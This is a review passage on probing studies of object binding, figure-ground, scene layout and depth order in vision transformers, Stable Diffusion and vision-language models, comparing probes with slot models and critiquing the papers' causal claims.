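Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for object binding, which here means representing that two patches belong to the same object. They trained probes on pairs of patches from ADE20K. If $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of the two patches, a linear probe predicts that they share an object with probability

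$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b)$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns positive numbers into probabilities above 0.5 and negative ones into probabilities below it.

This formula fails even in a simple case. Suppose all cube patches have the vector $c$ and all ball patches have the vector $d$. The probe correctly groups two cube patches only if $2w\cdot c+b>0$, and two ball patches only if $2w\cdot d+b>0$. The average of these two expressions is $w\cdot c+w\cdot d+b$, the probe's score for one cube patch and one ball patch. If the probe groups both matching pairs correctly, this score is also positive, so it wrongly groups the cube with the ball.

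A quadratic probe multiplies the two vectors instead of adding them:

$$p=\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y+b)$$

The learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ select the features to compare. If $c$ is (1, 0), $d$ is (0, 1), the matrices together multiply by 10 and $b$ is −5, then two cube patches score 5, which gives a probability of 0.993, and a mixed pair scores −5, which gives 0.007. Attention compares patches using the same kind of product, so a later layer could in principle make the same comparison.

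In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe clearly beat the linear one. It also beat a probe that first predicts the class of each patch and then compares the classes, which suggests that the vectors contain more than "car" or "chair". These are the best results for each network:

| Network | Accuracy | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
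| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The probe on DINOv2-Large avoids about 64% of the errors this baseline makes, while the probe on MAE avoids only 14%. All seven networks are vision transformers, so the architecture alone does not produce a strong signal. Li and colleagues suggest that DINO's training encourages binding because it rewards the network for producing similar descriptions of different crops of the same object.

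MAE features can still be useful for finding objects, despite a weak result for MAE. On VOC, DINOSAUR worked about as well with them as with DINOv2 features, though VOC photographs rarely require a model to tell many objects apart.

### What happens when the signal is scrambled

Li and colleagues then tried to disrupt the signal in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used the probe's matrix to pick out a "binding" part of each vector and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the altered network and also measured part of DINOv2's own training loss:

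| Share of patches shuffled | Segmentation by class, mIoU | Segmentation by object, mIoU | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

In the opposite experiment, they used the true outlines to replace each patch's binding part with the average for its object. Segmentation by object rose from 35.14 to 37.02. Segmentation by class rose to 44.91 when they replaced the parts halfway, but fell to 43.59 when they replaced them fully.

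Li and colleagues write in their abstract that ablating the signal "degrades downstream performance and works against the learning objective", but their limitations section says that the work does not establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on later tasks. The results support the more cautious statement. They show that segmentation depends on something in this part of the vector, but that part may also hold colour, class or position, which shuffling would scramble too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between binding and other features, and they don't report the effect of shuffling an unrelated part of the same size. The second experiment is more specific, but it supplies the correct grouping from labels, so some improvement in separating objects is expected.

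They also compared the probe's scores with the attention between patches in the next layer. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so the scores account for 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. A large correlation would have been surprising because attention has many other functions, but these correlations are weak evidence that the network uses the signal.

### How far the signal reaches

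Two patches of the same object are usually close together, and nearby patches tend to look alike. A probe could therefore score well without recognising whole objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this by measuring how the probe's result depends on distance. The table gives the binding probability for pairs of patches that really do belong to the same object, in an early layer of DINOv3. Distances are in patches:

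| Size of object | 0–3 apart | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 patches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 16–32 patches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 32–64 patches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 64 or more | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The probability falls from left to right but changes little from top to bottom, so distance matters much more than size. Singal describes the fall with the curve

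$$P(d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the first term fades, and $c$ is a floor that remains at any distance. On COCO images, $\lambda$ is about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43, so the fading term halves roughly every four patches. The decay appears with three kinds of probe and also in CLIP. In MAE the signal was too weak to measure a decay.

Large objects contain more distant pairs, so the probe does worse on them. Accuracy on same-object pairs falls from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. The 90.2% that Li and colleagues report is an average, so it doesn't show this drop. The 97.5% must come from a different layer or network than the table, where even the closest pairs reach only 0.74.

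The probe is also worse at separating objects of the same class. It correctly separates pairs such as two chairs 12 to 13 percentage points less often than pairs such as a chair and a lamp. Distance alone could produce this gap if same-class objects tend to be closer together and the probe wrongly joins nearby objects more often. Singal rules this out by comparing only pairs at similar distances and averaging the results, which still gives a gap of 12.6 points. Matching objects by size instead gives a gap of 13.1 points.

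Matching objects by size also removes an apparent effect of occlusion. Before matching, the probe scored 8 to 10 points higher on partly hidden objects than on others. After matching, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Singal's explanation is that partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. This is puzzling because larger objects lowered accuracy in the other test, but the matched comparison does not depend on this explanation.

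Singal accepts that the decay is mostly what you would expect if nearby patches have similar features, but two findings go beyond that. The floor means that some distant patches of an object remain linked, although it is hard to say how many without knowing how often the probe joins different objects at the same distance. The class gap is also about twice that of a classifier that compares only the overall similarity of two vectors, which is 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal links both findings to class, so the part of the signal that proximity explains least seems to represent that two patches are both "chair", not that they belong to the same chair. Singal leaves the cause open, but the candidates include position signals and the limited reach of attention.

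### Telling two zebras apart

Objects that look the same are the hardest test of binding. Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, their probe separated the identical cars, but near the top it grouped all the cars together. They proved that only the position signal can distinguish two identical patches, and found that the upper layers also contain less information about position. They suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and later discards it.

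*Objects as Addresses* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the upper layers by examining the attention mechanism. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. For each patch, the head compares the patch's query with the keys of all patches to compute attention weights, then uses those weights to average the patches' values.

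The test uses only objects of the same category in the same image. For example, it matches each pair of patches on one zebra with a pair on two different zebras that has the same distance and direction between the patches. Results are given as AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, with 0.5 for guessing. Without the matching, proximity alone reaches 0.79, so an uncontrolled test can be misleading. With the matching, the similarity of ordinary patch vectors gives only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight vision transformers, and the best comparison of queries, keys or attention gives 0.62 to 0.81.

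Patches of one object also tend to attend to the same region. The paper defines a patch's address as the average location it attends to, weighted by attention. For example, a patch that gives 70% of its attention to column 3 and 30% to column 5 has its address at column 3.6. When researchers paste identical zebras into a picture, each zebra has its own address in a late layer of DINOv2, and the address moves with the zebra. Parts of one person, such as the head and torso, have addresses similar enough to tell people apart with an AUC of 0.935.

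Queries and keys are calculated from the ordinary patch vectors, so those vectors must still contain the information that separates the zebras. Li and colleagues' probe merged identical cars near the top of the network, but it may only have failed to extract this information there. The two studies also used networks of different sizes, so their results are not exactly comparable.

Editing part of the query in one DINOv2 head redirected its attention to another individual. This shows how the head selects a region, but not whether the rest of the network depends on the result. Grouping patches by the same part of the query also separates objects of the same category better than grouping them by the final layer's features, with an FG-ARI of 0.615 compared with 0.289.

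Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested whether vision models group patches into objects by using the continuation of an outline from one patch to the next. They trained binding probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then scrambled the patches to break the outlines. The probes did worse on the scrambled blobs, but still far better than the 50.1% baseline, so continuity is only one of several cues. Some heads in the first few layers respond strongly to continuous outlines. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often weakened binding more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones.

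### Foreground and background

Separating foreground from background is a simpler task than binding because it needs only one yes-or-no answer per patch. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 networks on photographs with one dominant object. A linear probe on a large MAE network classified 98.1% of patches correctly, slightly more than on a large DINOv3 network (97.4%). MAE therefore learned something about objects despite its poor result on binding. It represents well where the foreground is, but much less clearly which foreground patches belong together.

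Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. The paper therefore also tested the probes on versions of the images with all the textures replaced by random ones, and on artificial shapes that often avoid the centre. Many probes worked just as well with the new textures. They tended to classify surrounded and convex regions as foreground, as people do, but showed no clear preference for symmetrical ones. On the original photographs, probes on networks with random weights did much worse than those on trained networks.

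Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, changed such a preference in BEiT, a network trained to fill in missing patches, and observed the network's own output. They showed it dart shapes, which are triangles with a notch in one side. With the notch masked, BEiT usually completed the triangle. When they reduced the output of one head in the first layer to 30%, BEiT's predictions shifted towards leaving the notch open. Unlike Sanghavi's ablation, this shows that the head influences what the network draws. The images were simple black-and-white shapes, so the head may matter less in photographs.

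### The layout inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that several slot models use as a decoder, also learned without depth labels. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for scene layout in its activations as it turned noise into a picture over 15 steps. They trained linear probes on 246 generated images and tested them on 371 others. Generated images have no true labels, so the researchers used outlines of the main object from one pretrained network and depth maps from another as labels.

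| | Trained generator | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main object, Dice (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Dice is twice the area shared by two masks divided by the sum of their areas, so a Dice of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of 0.74. The main object's outline appears in the activations by the second step, when the picture still looks like noise and the pretrained outlining network finds nothing in it. For an image of a hotel room, the probe recovered the depth layout at step 5, but the depth network could not do so until step 11.

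To test whether the generator uses this layout, Chen and colleagues moved the outline 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted the new outline, and kept the prompt, starting noise and weights fixed. The object usually moved, which shows that the activations influence the layout. The median Dice between the new outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. A similar change to the depth map reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

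This is stronger evidence that a model uses the information than the shuffling experiment on DINOv2, because the target was specific and the picture changed as intended. But the match was far from perfect, and the edited activations may carry other information. The outline also marks the main subject as a single region, so the experiment doesn't show that Stable Diffusion separates a cube from a ball.

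### Depth order

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested linear probes on pairs of labelled regions in photographs. The probes identified which region was farther away with an AUC of 0.997 for DINOv2 and 0.996 for Stable Diffusion. The AUCs were lower, at 0.844 and 0.848, for identifying whether two regions were parts of one object divided by something else, such as the two visible ends of a sofa. So these networks represent distance in a simpler form than the connection between separated parts. Singal's result on occlusion doesn't contradict this, because that test compared partly hidden objects with others and did not single out pairs from separate visible pieces.

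The depth score probably overstates what the networks have learned, because Zhan and colleagues used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and they did not control for vertical position in the image. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) found that in photographs, when one object was clearly lower than the other, the lower one was nearer in 76.3% of cases. When one was clearly larger, it was nearer in 58.1%. Slot models may use the same cues to order objects that don't overlap.

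Zou and Marttinen studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They trained probes to identify the nearer of two objects, using rendered scenes in which neither size nor height predicted the answer. Then they tested scenes in which the nearer object was higher in the picture, the reverse of the usual pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe found the correct order in 99.0% of these scenes, so the information was available. But the model answered correctly in only 42.8% of them and mostly gave the answer that height suggested.

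They then strengthened the probe's depth direction in the vectors of the two objects, using the order the probe had read and no depth labels for the test scenes. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, while strengthening random directions gave 41.5%. The method worked less well elsewhere. On the same kind of scene, Gemma-4-12B improved only from 34.0% to 37.6%. On photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 75.0% to 80.6% and Gemma-4-12B fell from 39.6% to 38.2%. A direction that a probe can read equally well in two models may therefore affect their answers very differently.

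The objects in Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes never hide each other, and the scenes include fog that thickens with distance. The probe may therefore rely partly on the fog, and it cannot show whether a model infers depth order from one object interrupting another's outline. *Holistic Order Prediction in Natural Scenes* (2025) treats whether one object obstructs another and whether it is closer as separate questions for each pair. A probe for obstruction, with size and height controlled as in Zou and Marttinen's study, would be the closest equivalent to the depth-order tests for slot models.

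### Slots and probes compared

A slot model produces a mask and a vector for each slot on any new image, without labels. But its designers built it to divide every image into slots, so the separate parts it produces are weak evidence that objects are a natural way to describe images. Nobody designed DINOv2 to represent whether two patches belong to the same object, so finding this information in its vectors is better evidence that ordinary training leads to object structure.

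However, the probe needs labels, and these also determine what counts as an object. ADE20K includes outlines of walls and sky as well as chairs, so a probe trained on it learns to treat each of them as one object. Singal found that the probe groups a mug's handle with the mug as readily as it groups two patches elsewhere on the mug. This may partly reflect the training labels, which mark the whole mug as one object.

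A probe for pairs also doesn't necessarily divide the image consistently. It can link the left end of a sofa to the middle and the middle to the right end, yet predict that the two ends belong to different objects. The decay with distance makes this likely for large objects. Slots avoid the contradiction because assigning every patch to its strongest slot always gives separate groups. Getting objects from a pairwise probe requires a clustering step and a way to resolve such conflicts. Like slot models that predict patch features, the probe can't outline the hidden part of the ball.

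*Objects as Addresses* comes closest to reading objects directly from a network without slots. It trains no binding probe and gets the grouping from queries that the network already computes, but the researchers needed labelled images to choose which head to use.
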